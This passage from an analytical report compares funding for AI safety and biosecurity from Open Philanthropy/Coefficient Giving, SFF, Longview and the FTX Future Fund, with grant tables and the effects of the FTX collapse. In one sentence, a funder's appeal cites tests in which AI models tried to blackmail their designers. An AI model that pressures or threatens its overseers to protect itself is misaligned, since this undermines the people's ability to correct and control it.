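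The reversal was reasonable as a decision about staff time. Senior attention may matter most in a field that barely exists, and Karnofsky planned to review the arrangement after about a year. Open Philanthropy didn't decide in 2016 to give AI more money than biosecurity, which would have been much harder to defend.

### What happened to the reasons after 2016

Open Philanthropy's reasons for funding biosecurity soon became narrower, and it began paying for work that the existing field mostly didn't do. When it made its large grant to the Center for Health Security, it said that there was little independent policy research on pandemics, and that almost nobody had recently worked on pandemics that could become global catastrophes.

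Zabel, who worked on biosecurity and other catastrophic risks at Open Philanthropy, explained this focus in a conference talk (Zabel 2017). She and her colleagues were mainly concerned with events that would be deadlier than the 1918 flu and might kill hundreds of millions of people or more. Their best guess was that deliberate attacks were the greatest danger and natural outbreaks the least. She said that discussing events with more than a million deaths had been close to taboo in the field until very recently.

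This weakened one of the main reasons for favoring biosecurity in 2015, that the same project might help against both natural and engineered pandemics. Zabel thought lobbying governments to take biosecurity seriously might still help against both, but she expected vaccines or drugs for the worst engineered threats to be mostly useful only against those threats.

She also thought biological threats posed a smaller risk to the long-term future than AI did, and that work on them had less upside, because well-designed AI could greatly improve human life while biosecurity could at best prevent a catastrophe. She nevertheless called catastrophic biological risk a high priority. Years without funding had driven people out of the field, and she saw many useful projects that newcomers could take on.

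Public spending on biosecurity had also attracted Open Philanthropy, since a private donor might influence how governments used it. In *Open Philanthropy Project Biosecurity Update (2018)*, Zabel (2018) said that biosecurity as a whole had far more people and money than AI safety, but that the amount of work addressing the worst risks was what mattered. Some areas relevant only to those risks seemed badly neglected. By that measure, biosecurity looked more like AI safety, a small field short of people.

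Zabel was not sure that more money would fix this. Open Philanthropy had accepted six people into a program for early-career researchers, and she was wary of pushing others into careers that she and her colleagues did not yet understand well. She also urged people in the field to be cautious about sharing information about pathogens, because some of it could help an attacker, but she admitted that too much caution made it hard to recruit anyone or explain what needed doing. These are reasons for a biosecurity program to grow slowly even if its funder thinks the problem is very important.

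In January 2018, Open Philanthropy published a framework for dividing its money among causes. It proposed to split its capital into "buckets", each with its own moral and practical assumptions, instead of comparing every grant on one scale. It expected at least half of the total to go to buckets for improving the long-term future, which covered both AI and biosecurity. The framework did not rank the two causes or divide the money between them.

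In principle, this put the two fields in competition, because a grant had to do more good per dollar than the last dollar spent from the same bucket. But Open Philanthropy intended to give each specialist program a fairly stable annual budget, let that program's staff choose most of its grants, and phase in major changes over several years. It could then increase the AI budget without showing that a particular AI grant was better than a particular biosecurity grant.

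The framework also helped biosecurity in two ways. The long-term share was so large partly because staff believed that transformative AI might make the present an unusually good time to influence the future, and biosecurity could draw on that larger share too. Open Philanthropy also wanted to spend at least $50 million a year on scientific research for separate reasons, such as attracting good scientific advisers, and pandemic research could serve that goal as well as biosecurity.

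The AI safety field was small in 2015 but had grown a great deal by October 2025. When Coefficient Giving appealed for more funders, it said they could support many more concrete projects than in the recent past, and that more qualified researchers wanted to work on them. It also said experiments were now confirming risks that had once been theoretical, including tests in which models tried to blackmail their designers.

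Coefficient argued that AI safety was still neglected by comparing it with climate change. It estimated that the roughly $9–15 billion philanthropists gave to reduce climate risks in 2023 was about 20 times what they gave to AI safety in 2024. That implies roughly $450–750 million for AI safety, which is large enough that whether the field counts as neglected depends heavily on the comparison. A comparison with philanthropic spending on the worst pandemics would have been more useful for choosing between Coefficient's AI safety and biosecurity programs.

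Coefficient also told outside donors that it could usually find them AI grants 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as the last dollar Good Ventures gave to AI. That estimate mostly reflects who gives the money. Good Ventures was a poor fit for some promising grantees, such as certain conservative policy groups. Other organizations wanted only a minority of their funding to come from any one donor, so each outside dollar could let them accept roughly another dollar from Good Ventures. The same could be true of biosecurity groups that depend on one funder, so the estimate doesn't show that AI grants do more good than biosecurity grants.

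Coefficient opened its appeal for AI safety funding by pointing out that leading AI models were outperforming human experts on virology tasks relevant to making new pathogens, and that GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, had reached the company's "High" risk level for biological and chemical misuse. Ten years earlier, in 2015, the misuse of biology had been a reason to rank biosecurity above AI.

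## In what sense biosecurity has come second

A funder can put biosecurity second to AI in four ways: by saying that AI matters more, giving AI more money, assigning AI more staff and more of its leaders' time, or sending the next available dollar to AI. These don't always go together. In both 2015 and 2016, Open Philanthropy put less money into the field it ranked higher. In 2015 it ranked biosecurity first, but it made one AI grant, $1,186,000 for FLI's research projects, and one biosecurity grant, $300,000 for the Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense. In 2016 it ranked AI first but recommended about twice as much money for biosecurity as for AI.

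Open Philanthropy has said little about the ranking since. Its 2018 framework did not rank the two causes. Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (2024) announced a decision to expand work on global catastrophic risks, a category that includes both. The program updates in its review of 2024 cover both fields without ranking them. The claim that biosecurity ranks second therefore rests mostly on documents from 2016 and on how the organization has since allocated its money and staff.

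### Ten years of grants

Good Ventures publishes a dated list of its grants, each filed under one or more programs. The list is a fair substitute for Open Philanthropy's own database, which Open Philanthropy described in its review of 2024 as almost totally redundant with the Good Ventures list. The figures below for 2019 to 2023 are sums of the list's entries, excluding grants filed under both AI and biosecurity or under both science and biosecurity. The 2016 figures are from Karnofsky, and those from 2024 onward are Coefficient's own totals.

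| Period | AI | Biosecurity | Biosecurity's share of the two | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $1.2M | $0.3M | 20% | Published grants |
| 2016 | about $11M | a bit over $21M | about 66% | Annual review |
| June–December 2019 | $3M | $20M | 86% | Published grants |
| 2020 | $13M | $27M | 68% | Published grants |
| 2021 | $82M | $10M | 11% | Published grants |
| 2022 | $74M | $36M | 33% | Published grants |
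| 2023 | $66M | $39M | 37% | Published grants |
| 2024 | $168M | $30M | 15% | Coefficient's totals |
| 2025 | $351M | $65M | 16% | Coefficient's totals |
| 2026 | over $1bn expected for the full year | over $150M by early September | Not comparable | Coefficient's totals |

The table skips 2017, 2018 and the first five months of 2019, so it can't show when AI funding first exceeded biosecurity funding. Two large AI grants fall in that gap, one to OpenAI in 2017 and one in 2019 to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. Either could have put AI ahead in the year it was made.

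Biosecurity was clearly ahead in 2020, and COVID-19 explains only part of that lead. About half of that year's biosecurity money was awarded in February, before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic. The largest grant was $8 million for the biosecurity program of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security nonprofit. Many grants for COVID tests and drugs are also listed under science, so the table excludes them.

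In 2021 the order reversed, largely because of one grantee, CSET. It received $8 million in January and $38.9 million in August, together 57% of the year's AI money. Without those two grants, AI would have received 3.5 times as much as biosecurity instead of 8.3 times. CSET also received $3.3 million for a biosecurity project that August, a third of the year's biosecurity money.

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security has had a similar effect on the biosecurity totals. Its $16 million grant dominated the 2016 total, and in September 2019 it received $19.5 million, the only grant filed purely under biosecurity in the last seven months of that year. (Good Ventures lists a second grant to the center that month, for $19.9 million and with nearly the same title. It looks like a duplicate, so the table counts only one.) The center's next large grant, for $10 million, came in March 2023. That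 year, the center, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the research organization RAND received $31.8 million in three grants, 81% of all the biosecurity money.

There are so few large grants that a single year's totals are weak evidence of priorities. From 2020 through 2023, AI received about $235 million and biosecurity about $113 million, or roughly a third of the combined total. Biosecurity was clearly second, but much closer to AI than in any figure Coefficient has published since.

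Including the science grants would raise biosecurity's share for those four years to about 41%. But half of the added money is a single $24 million grant to the Arc Institute, which does basic biomedical research. Good Ventures also lists a $24 million grant to Arc three months earlier, under science alone. The two may be the same grant, and in either case much of Arc's research has little to do with pandemics.

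### The break between 2023 and 2024

Biosecurity's share was 37% in 2023 and 15% in 2024, but the two percentages measure different things. The 2023 figure covers only grants that Good Ventures has published. Coefficient's totals for later years are commitments, including some that are not on any public list.

The AI category is also wider from 2024 on because it includes fieldbuilding. Earlier fieldbuilding grants often went under a general heading. In November 2023, for example, Good Ventures made two grants worth $3.4 million for MATS, a program that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors, and filed both under "Global Catastrophic Risks".

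Other donors, who supplied about 15% of the money Open Philanthropy raised or directed in 2024, further complicate the comparison. Open Philanthropy's database generally left out their grants, and Coefficient has not said how much of their money its yearly totals include.

These differences probably don't account for the whole drop. If biosecurity's share in 2024 had really been 37%, its $30 million would imply about $50 million for AI. Coefficient reported $168 million for AI, so the remaining $118 million or so would have to be money of a kind the older list leaves out, which is a lot to attribute to differences in accounting. *Historical EA funding data* (Jacco Rubens, 2025), a rough breakdown of Open Philanthropy's grants, also found more money going to AI than in the previous five years or so, with the other longtermist areas about level. AI's lead very likely widened, though by less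 than a direct comparison of 2023 with 2024 suggests.

### What Coefficient committed in 2024, 2025 and 2026

The totals for the last three years come from a September 9, 2026 post by Emily Oehlsen, Coefficient Giving's president, announcing that the organization was scaling up both programs. Some copies of the post are unsigned, but its author describes having led both programs for 18 months, which fits the date when Open Philanthropy put Oehlsen in charge of AI as well as biosecurity. Her Coefficient Giving staff profile, *Emily Oehlsen*, lists the same role.

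In 2025, funding for AI safety grew by a factor of 2.1 and funding for biosecurity by a factor of 2.2, so biosecurity's share of the combined total barely changed, from 15% to 16%. Biosecurity's dollar increase was smaller, at $35 million compared with $183 million for AI safety, because it started from a much smaller base.

The 2026 figures don't yet show whether biosecurity's share has fallen since 2025, because the AI figure is a forecast for the whole year and the biosecurity figure stops in early September. Dividing $1 billion by $150 million gives a ratio of 6.7:1, compared with 5.4:1 in 2025, and puts biosecurity at 13% of the total. If biosecurity commitments continued at the same pace through December, they would come to about $217 million, and the ratio would be 4.6:1. Matching the 2025 ratio would take about $185 million, or $35 million more in just under four months. Both 2026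 figures are also minimums ("over $1 billion", "more than $150 million"), so the ratios based on them are approximate.

By then, biosecurity funding had already exceeded the forecast from Coefficient Giving's biosecurity team, which said in its call for proposals earlier in the year that it expected to direct more than $100 million in 2026.

Large grants now affect the comparison even more than they did in 2021. Resolution's $160 million grant is about as large as all of Coefficient's biosecurity commitments between the start of the year and the date of the post. Most of the grants over $20 million that Coefficient has ever made for catastrophic risks date from 2026. Even the larger biosecurity grants on its public list from the previous couple of years are much smaller, such as $6.5 million for the Council on Strategic Risks and $5.1 million for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, both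 policy groups.

Oehlsen gives two main reasons for the increase, both of which she presents as reasons why the AI work "in particular" is urgent. One is that many experts now expect transformative AI sooner than they used to, possibly within a few years. She also expects it sooner than she did, because of fast progress in what models can do, the spread of AI agents that write software, the revenue growth of the leading AI companies and her own daily use of the technology. She is unsure of these projections but thinks most of the work would be worth doing even if transformative AI were further away.

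Her other reason is that a lot of new philanthropic money may be coming. Nobody knows how much or when, but an organization needs time to hire and plan before it can spend a large sum well. Money that helps a group expand now is therefore worth more than the same money in two years. This argument applies to biosecurity as much as to AI, and also to causes unrelated to either. Coefficient is increasing its giving to global health and farm animal welfare in the same year.

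The post gives no separate reason for the growth in biosecurity, but the biosecurity team gave one in its call for proposals. It named mirror bacteria and viruses engineered with AI tools as possible sources of some of the biggest risks to humanity. Mirror bacteria, which nobody has made, would be built from mirror-image versions of the molecules that living things use, and immune systems might fail to recognize them. In 2024 an Open Philanthropy grantee, the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, worked with more than 30 scientists, including two Nobel laureates, on an article in *Science* and a 300-page technical report about the danger. Despite this new threat, biosecurity funding that year was the lowest since 2021, by Coefficient's figures.

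### Staff and leaders' time

Coefficient has 43 AI grant staff and 11 people on its biosecurity list, a ratio of about 4:1, which is somewhat more even than the 5.4:1 split in money. The counts are rough, because Manifund's AI figure counts people who work on grants, while the biosecurity list may include others, and operations staff serve both programs. Still, biosecurity seems to have more people for each dollar it gives away. One reason may be that its grants are smaller, since a $160 million grant takes less than 32 times the work of a $5 million one.

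Biosecurity came first in one respect, as it reported to Oehlsen, the organization's second-in-command, for more than half a year before AI did. She took over biosecurity in mid-2024, while she was also responsible for science and global health research, and added AI in early 2025. The order may reflect the timing of a reorganization more than any judgment about the two fields.

Since then most of the visible attention has gone to AI. The September 2026 post covers biosecurity in one sentence of figures. The four recent grants it names (to Resolution, Redwood, Epoch and Jacob Tsimerman's institute) are all for AI. The post also announces a program to start new AI safety organizations and the hiring of Caleb Watney to lead AI policy work in Washington. Claire Zabel, who explained Open Philanthropy's biosecurity strategy at conferences in 2017 and 2018, now runs a team planning for the possibility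 that transformative AI arrives within a few years.

A public post is weak evidence of how leaders spend their time. But Oehlsen also writes that staff time is the main limit on how much more Coefficient can do, so attention matters a lot. Whichever field gets the next experienced grantmaker will probably be able to spend more, regardless of the budget.

### Where the next dollar goes

Biosecurity received 16% of the additional $218 million that Coefficient committed to the two fields in 2025, almost the same as its share of the existing money. Coefficient was therefore expanding both programs roughly in proportion. The growth figures don't suggest that it gave biosecurity priority for new money, as a funder might if it decided that a field with a small share had been neglected.

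People seeking funding in the autumn of 2026 had better prospects if they worked on AI than on biosecurity. Project Tailwind, a new program for founders of AI safety organizations, was taking expressions of interest with no deadline. It offered $200,000 to $2 million to get started, and $20 million to more than $200 million for projects ready to grow. According to Manifund, the program automatically screened out submissions unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI.

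The biosecurity call for proposals had closed on May 11, and the team was not sure when it would hold another. Founders could still email proposals, but the team warned that it would hold these to a high standard and would not answer all of them. A founder with a plan for cheaper respirators could get money this way, or through Coefficient's general programs for training and events, but the chances were lower. The team may have been too busy to do more, since it had already committed 1.5 times what it expected to give in the whole year.

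None of this shows whether the next dollar would do more good in AI safety or in biosecurity. In the post, Oehlsen does not estimate what an extra million dollars would achieve in each field. Oehlsen writes that Coefficient expects to keep turning down good proposals so that it can concentrate on its most important bets, but does not explain how Coefficient compares an AI bet with a biosecurity one.

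Coefficient may not get to decide where additional money goes, either. In its review of 2024, Open Philanthropy said that its partners care about different causes and that it would be wrong to treat their money as interchangeable. The split between causes was becoming a less reliable guide to what its leaders would choose if it were up to them. If the new donors Coefficient hopes for mostly want to fund AI safety, that field's share will rise even if Coefficient's staff come to think biosecurity is a better use of the money.

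Manifund reports that Coefficient plans to invest some of the new money in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies. By default, the shares will go to the Against Malaria Foundation so that neither Coefficient nor Good Ventures has a financial stake in the companies. According to the foundation, Coefficient expects to have invested several hundred million dollars this way by the end of 2027. That could be more than the entire biosecurity budget, and there is no public breakdown between the two fields.

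### The Survival and Flourishing Fund

SFF does not publish its grants by cause, so its split has to be estimated. One way is to assign each of the 89 organizations it recommended in 2025 to one or two causes, based on the past two years of work described on the organization's website. The two-year limit matters because several of SFF's older grantees have since switched to AI.

Some organizations work on several problems, so this method produces a range for each cause. The low figure counts only grants to organizations that clearly work mainly in that field. The high figure adds the full grants to organizations that work in that field and one other. The range is $28.2–30.6 million for AI (midpoint $29.4 million) and $2.3–2.9 million for biosecurity (midpoint $2.6 million).

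That is about 11:1, twice Coefficient's ratio in the same year. Even the lowest AI figure and the highest biosecurity figure give almost 10:1, so only large classification errors would substantially change the result. Biosecurity was still SFF's second-largest identifiable cause. Other global catastrophic risks, such as nuclear war, received about $160,000.

SFF recommended $63.1 million in its 2026 main round, but divided it into tracks that don't correspond to causes. The "Freedom" track received $31.2 million, the "Main" track $13.5 million and the "Fairness" track $8.0 million. SFF attributes the other $10.4 million to an average of its evaluators' recommendations. A biosecurity group could in principle have received money through any of the tracks. SFF had expected to give away only $2–4 million through the Freedom track, which suggests that it doesn't hold evaluators to fixed budgets.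 The 2025 proportions are therefore a poor guide to 2026.

SFF's other plans for 2026 are better evidence of where its next dollar will go. It added three smaller rounds of $2–4 million each, for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, but none for biosecurity. Each round is about as large as the total biosecurity received in 2025. SFF also announced a prize of $5–20 million for inspections between leading AI laboratories, to which Jaan Tallinn will contribute at least $5 million. Tallinn's stated priorities for the fund are almost entirely about restricting AI or using it well. SFF has no permanent cause teams whose sizes could be compared, but in 2026 it set up a panel of outside organizations to give opinions on disputed grants. Three of the four members it has named are AI safety groups, and the other is a technology policy think tank.

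### Longview and the smaller funders

Longview Philanthropy has put biosecurity behind both AI and nuclear weapons. At the start of 2026, it had six grantmakers for AI and four for nuclear weapons. Its nuclear team had organized a summit for wealthy donors and helped launch a $10 million consortium to revive philanthropy in that field. Longview mentioned no equivalent team or fund for biosecurity. Its Emerging Challenges Fund made six grants in 2025, and the only biological work it described among them was research on whether AI could make it easier to misuse biology.

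Longview doesn't publish a split by cause. Manifund guesses that about $60 million of the more than $75 million Longview directed in 2025 went to AI safety, which leaves roughly $15 million for nuclear weapons and everything else. Individual donors may have given to biosecurity on Longview's advice. Good Ventures also paid Longview $225,000 for two biosecurity events on far-UVC in late 2022 and early 2023.

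Because the LTFF's successor requires a link to AI, most biosecurity work has no rank there at all.

The OpenAI Foundation may turn out to be an exception. Bio-resilience is one of four areas in its AI resilience program, along with cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people. By November 2026, one of the program's three publicly named staff, Dan Wattendorf, was its head of bio-resilience, while the foundation was still advertising for a program officer for AI model safety. Biosecurity was therefore slightly ahead in staffing, though it may not receive more money than AI model safety.

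## How the FTX Future Fund divided its grants

In its first four months, the FTX Future Fund made more grants for AI than for biosecurity but put more money into biosecurity. *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, 2022) reported 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. Of these, 76 were for AI and totalled $20 million, while 30 were for "Biorisk and Recovery from Catastrophe", the fund's nearest category to biosecurity, and totalled $30 million. Biosecurity therefore received 60% of the money for the two fields, compared with about a third in Open Philanthropy's published grants for 2022.

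The fund gave $34 million to projects to build up the effective altruism movement, more than it gave to either AI or biosecurity. About $14 million of that went to the Centre for Effective Altruism. AI and biosecurity together received 38% of the fund's total.

### Who chose the grants

The fund made grants through regranting, through an open call, and directly to projects its staff had found themselves. The split between AI safety and biosecurity was very different across the three.

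| Route | All areas | AI | Biorisk and recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 168 grants, $31M | 60 grants, $11M | 11 grants, $1M |
| Open call | 69 grants, $27M | 15 grants, $5M | 16 grants, $12M |
| Staff-led | 25 grants, $73M | 1 grant, $5M | 3 grants, $18M |
| Total | 262 grants, $132M | 76 grants, $20M | 30 grants, $30M |

The dollar columns don't add up exactly because the fund rounded each figure. Subtracting the first two routes from the totals leaves $4 million for AI and $17 million for biosecurity, but the Future Fund (2022) reported $5 million and $18 million in its breakdown of staff-led grants.

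Biosecurity received more than AI safety only because the staff invested $10 million in HelixNano, a company preparing to test a vaccine against all variants of COVID-19. Without that investment, each field would have received $20 million.

The other two staff-led biosecurity grants, worth about $8 million in total, are hard to identify. In *ftx grants*, a copy of the fund's public list from late July 2022, the largest biological entries after HelixNano are $3.6 million for AVECRIS, a vaccine developer, and $2 million for Sherlock Biosciences, which develops diagnostic tests. Those two fall short of $8 million, so at least one grant of roughly $4 million or more seems to be missing from the list. The staff's single AI grant is also missing. The only $5 million AI entry is for Ought, which was building a research assistant using a language model, and that money came through a regrantor.

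### Regranting favored AI

The fund started its regranting program with 20 people in late February and expanded it to more than 100 in April. Each regrantor had a budget of between $100,000 and a few million dollars. When a regrantor recommended a grant, the staff checked it mainly for possible harms, conflicts of interest and effects on the effective altruism community, and usually approved it within 72 hours. The fund paid regrantors according to how much they gave and how good their grants were. It also took recommendations from more than 50 people who had no budgets.

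One grant to Ought made up nearly half the regranting money for AI. The other 59 AI grants averaged about $100,000, roughly the same as the 11 biosecurity grants, so the rest of AI's lead over biosecurity came from the larger number of grants.

Many of these grants paid for one person's time. Thomas Kwa, for example, received $37,500 for three months of AI safety research. More than 20 university students received $3,000 to $20,000 each for summer research or study, mostly in AI safety. A student can start this kind of work with money for living costs and perhaps some computing power. Laboratory biology needs equipment, supervision and safety approvals, so a small personal grant is less useful there.

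The regrantors' networks probably affected the split as well. The program was meant to draw on people the staff didn't know, and regrantors who worked in AI safety would have known more candidates in that field. But the fund did not publish a list of regrantors, so outsiders can't check how many of them knew biosecurity well. More than half had made no grants by mid-June, so the split reflects the contacts of the minority who had.

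Regranting could work well for biosecurity when the right person was involved. One regrantor read a paper on the Biological Weapons Convention by Braden Leach, a law student with an offer from a law firm. The fund approved a $175,000 grant within 24 hours of the regrantor's recommendation, and Leach went into biosecurity policy instead of joining the firm.

### The open call favored biosecurity

The fund made almost the same number of grants in the two fields through its open call, but the biosecurity grants averaged about $750,000 and the AI grants about $330,000. The fund gave SecureBio $1.2 million to hire several key staff, and gave Guoliang Liu of Virginia Tech $500,000 to develop a thin film for more comfortable protective equipment. The only comparably large AI grant was $1.5 million to Lionel Levine's group at Cornell for work on alignment theory.

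Biological projects often need money for materials, laboratory staff and trials before anyone knows whether a product works. The July list, for example, includes $1.55 million for a Boston University laboratory developing a faster way to make antibodies, and $1 million for Piezo Therapeutics, which was working on a new way to deliver mRNA vaccines. The list doesn't show whether either grant came through the open call.

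Through the call, the fund also found biosecurity projects that it might otherwise have missed. Beckstead and colleagues judged the call's performance on this "as expected in biosecurity, worse in other areas". Their examples included a cheap protective suit, two methods of inactivating viruses and two projects on international controls for biological risks. Regrantors could have backed some of these, so their small biosecurity total doesn't mean that the field lacked projects.

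COVID-19 may have helped biosecurity applicants meet the fund's three-week deadline, which favored people whose work was already under way. Two years into the pandemic, many scientists and companies had experience with vaccines, masks or disinfection that they could turn into a proposal in that time. One reader of the update doubted that three weeks was long enough for people outside effective altruism to devise a fundable project, especially if they had full-time jobs.

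### Staff choices and the direction of the fund

The staff-led grants, which did not test a new grantmaking method, averaged nearly $3 million. The staff expected that other funders would have paid for most of the best ones anyway. The fund may therefore have added less to biosecurity than its $10 million for HelixNano suggests, though the staff did not say whether the company had other offers.

Biosecurity's lead over AI might not have lasted. By June the team was most enthusiastic about regranting, which had given AI eleven times as much as biosecurity. It was less enthusiastic about the open call, which had taken about twice as much time as the team had hoped, and did not plan to repeat it in the next few months. The fund had set aside more than $100 million for regranting and used about $31 million. If regrantors had spent the other $69 million in the same proportions, AI's total would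 have risen to about $44 million and biosecurity's to about $32 million, not counting any new staff-led grants.

This is only a projection, and four months of grants are too few to show whether the team had a settled preference between the fields. Its main aim for 2022 was to test ways of giving money away, not to reach a particular split. It also had about $25 million in likely grants still to finalize, half the amount it had given to AI and biosecurity combined.

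The figures are better evidence that biosecurity had more projects to fund. A new funder with a very small staff found $30 million worth of projects in four months, not far below the $36 million in biosecurity grants that Open Philanthropy published for the whole year. It is less clear whether they were the right projects.

### Vaccines, shelters and what counted as biosecurity

The fund invested much of its biosecurity money in companies. Its July list includes six investments, totaling $17.8 million, in vaccines, diagnostic tests, protective equipment and software for clinical trials. If the fund counted all six as biosecurity, its ordinary biosecurity grants came to about $12 million, well below AI's $20 million. These investments are not quite equivalent to grants, because an investor may get its money back and a promising vaccine company has more potential backers than a group studying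 weapons treaties.

Some of the investments were also aimed only partly at the worst pandemics. HelixNano's vaccine targeted a virus that was already circulating. AVECRIS hoped to let many places make their own vaccines, and Sherlock was working on paper tests that would not need electricity. Technology like this might help against a far deadlier pathogen, but it would also be useful in an ordinary outbreak.

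The category was broader still because it included "recovery from catastrophe." One $32,000 regrant paid for a master's degree in architecture for a student interested in designing shelters where part of civilization could survive. Such projects were tiny compared with the vaccine investments, and leaving them out would barely change the split between AI safety and biosecurity.

A commenter on the FTX Future Fund's launch post noticed that a $470,000 grant to Charity Entrepreneurship, for starting new health security charities, disappeared from the fund's website after the end of August. The June totals are therefore a safer basis for comparison than later copies of the fund's grant list.

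### What the fund said it wanted

Besides AI and biosecurity, the fund's interests at its launch included effective altruism, economic growth, better institutions and relations between great powers. When asked how economic growth compared with AI or biosecurity, the team said it had "a more robust interest" in neglected existential risks such as those two.

The fund was especially keen on projects that could eventually make good use of tens or hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Biosecurity had several candidates. In *Concrete Biosecurity Projects (some of which could be big)*, Snyder-Beattie and Alley proposed a center for detecting biological threats early, among other projects. They thought most of the projects on their list could each cut catastrophic biological risk by more than about 1% of its current level, though they had not investigated the details thoroughly. SecureBio's grant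 was for similar work, including an early warning system, screening of all synthetic DNA orders, and better protective equipment for essential workers.

The fund also held a public competition for project ideas. One biorisk entry, *Monitoring and advocacy to make Zoonotic Risk Prediction projects safer*, addressed research that collects and tests animal viruses to learn which might infect people. This work can itself cause an outbreak, so the entry proposed tracking the projects through public information and pressing for safer practices. The fund's team later said that the competition and its other public forms for suggestions had been less useful than it hoped.

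Some applicants to the open call asked for tens or even hundreds of millions of dollars at once, but the fund wanted projects that started small and grew after showing results, and it found few of them. This helps explain why vaccine companies dominated its biosecurity funding. They already had products to test, while most of the infrastructure on lists like Snyder-Beattie and Alley's had not been built yet.

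### The AI prize of September 2022

In September the fund offered prizes of $15,000 to $1.5 million for work that would inform or change its assumptions about AI. Three of these assumptions included numbers, which Beckstead gave as personal estimates, not the team's agreed view. All three were about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can do any human job at low cost.

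| Claim | Beckstead's estimate | Change needed for $500,000 |
|---|---|---|
| If AGI arrives by 2070, loss of control over it will cause extinction or drastically limit humanity's potential | 15% | To 7% or 35% |
| AGI will arrive by 2043 | 20% | To 10% or 45% |
| AGI will arrive by 2100 | 60% | To 30% |

The fund would pay $1.5 million for an argument that moved either of the first two estimates below 3% or above 75%. Independent forecasters would also review some entries, in case the fund had been unfair to arguments it didn't want to accept.

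The announcement called AI "one of our top funding priorities" and said that better answers could change how the fund allocated hundreds of millions of dollars. The fund had given only $20 million to AI by June, so its early grants evidently understated how much the team cared about the field.

But the team also thought it quite possible that concern about AI was "a misguided sideshow", that AI deserved even more attention, or that the fund was working on the wrong parts of the problem. The prize announcement gave no estimate of the danger from pandemics and did not mention where the money would go if concern about AI proved misguided. It shows that AI ranked high, but biosecurity may have ranked equally high.

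After FTX's bankruptcy, Beckstead wrote that the prizes were very unlikely to be paid. Open Philanthropy (2023) ran a smaller contest in their place and awarded $225,000 to six winners.

### Bankman-Fried's spending on pandemic policy

Sam Bankman-Fried also spent heavily on pandemic policy outside the Future Fund, partly through Guarding Against Pandemics, a nonprofit that lobbied for public spending on preparedness. It began in July 2020, and his brother Gabriel was a director. According to the EA Forum's *Guarding Against Pandemics*, its early work included campaigning for President Biden's pandemic plan and funding a Denver ballot initiative on pandemic research.

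After failing to get the $30 billion they wanted from Congress, the brothers turned to a ballot initiative in California, to which the group gave $12 million. Dustin Moskovitz's philanthropy added $9.5 million, according to a report by the news site Puck that Election Law Blog excerpted. Supporters postponed the initiative from that fall until 2024, according to a *Washington Post* article quoted in Senger's opinion piece, *Sam Bankman-Fried and the Pandemic Industrial Complex*.

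Give Freely, a site that summarizes charities' tax filings, lists Guarding Against Pandemics' 2022 revenue as $23.7 million but does not name the donors. Grantable's *Guarding Against Pandemics* lists revenue of only $25 for 2023, after FTX failed, which suggests that the group had depended almost entirely on the Bankman-Frieds and their associates. Impala, another database of filings, shows that the group made about ten grants in 2022, worth nearly $11.7 million. Most of that was probably the California money, so adding the two figures would count it twice.

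Protect Our Future was a political action committee whose stated purpose was to elect candidates who would work to prevent pandemics. Bankman-Fried supplied $27 million of the $28.5 million it received in 2022, according to The Star News Network's *FTX Founder Funded Phoenix-Based PAC That Helped Democrats in 2022* (2022). By late May it had spent $19 million, all on Democratic House races. Bloomberg News reported in *Crypto’s Bankman-Fried Gave $16 Million to Super PACs in April* (2022) that $10.5 million of this went to support Carrick Flynn, who lost his Oregon primary.

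Bankman-Fried's family had a separate foundation, Building a Stronger Future, which promised the news organization ProPublica (2022) $5 million over three years for reporting that included pandemic preparedness and biological threats. ProPublica received $1.6 million and later said it would return the money.

Adding just the $27 million for Protect Our Future to the Future Fund's $30 million would bring the total for pandemics to $57 million, nearly three times what the fund gave to AI. That total fairly indicates how much Bankman-Fried was willing to spend in the name of preventing pandemics, but it is a poor measure of biosecurity grantmaking because nearly half of it was campaign money that laboratories and policy groups could not have applied for.

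## What the FTX collapse did to each field

The Future Fund's team resigned on November 10, 2022, the night before FTX filed for bankruptcy. Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote that they could no longer process grants and that the fund would probably fail to honor many of its commitments.

There is evidence that after FTX collapsed, some grantees never received money they had been promised, and bankruptcy lawyers demanded back money that grantees had already spent. There is also evidence that the remaining funders had more applicants and so turned down some projects that had no connection to FTX. Both fields also lost whatever FTX would have given later. Nobody has published an estimate of the total loss to AI safety or to biosecurity.

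### Unpaid grants

No public total exists for the grants FTX promised and never paid, so most of the evidence comes from individual grantees.

Reuters' *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (2023) reports on students including Korbinian Kettnaker, who had just begun a doctorate in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge. The Future Fund had awarded him $158,000 for four years of tuition and living costs, but none of it had arrived by November. His college gave him until January 31 to find other funding. He found none and left the day after the deadline. His subject is closer to AI safety than to biosecurity, though not typical of either.

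On the biosecurity side, ProPublica gave up its entire $5 million grant, including the part it had already received. Days after the bankruptcy, Fortune reported in *FTX bankruptcy puts charitable donations in doubt* (2022) that the Bankman-Fried family foundation had put the remaining two-thirds of the grant on hold. In December, ProPublica said it would continue its reporting on pandemics and biological threats, paying for it with other resources.

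Stanford's Center for Innovation in Global Health had received $1.5 million from the Future Fund, according to Devex's *What will FTX's collapse mean for global health and development*. The center was to divide the money into seed grants for work on preventing the next pandemic. Stanford later took down its announcement of the gift. Grants like this could spread the damage to researchers who had never applied to FTX but were expecting money from an organization that had.

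SecureBio, another Future Fund grantee, seems to have fared better, since Open Philanthropy later gave it a larger grant. But that grant came two years after the collapse, so it is weak evidence that Open Philanthropy filled the immediate funding gap.

The largest visible loss in either field was at Guarding Against Pandemics, the Bankman-Frieds' lobbying group, whose revenue fell to almost nothing after 2022. There is no sign that anyone replaced this money. AI safety had no FTX-funded lobbying group of comparable size.

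### The bankruptcy estate's claims

A bankruptcy estate is the pool of assets from which a failed company's customers and other creditors hope to recover their money. The people running it can try to reclaim earlier payments, which is called a clawback. Reuters reported that payments made in the 90 days before a bankruptcy filing could be clawed back. For FTX, that period began in mid-August 2022, well after the Future Fund had announced its first $132 million.

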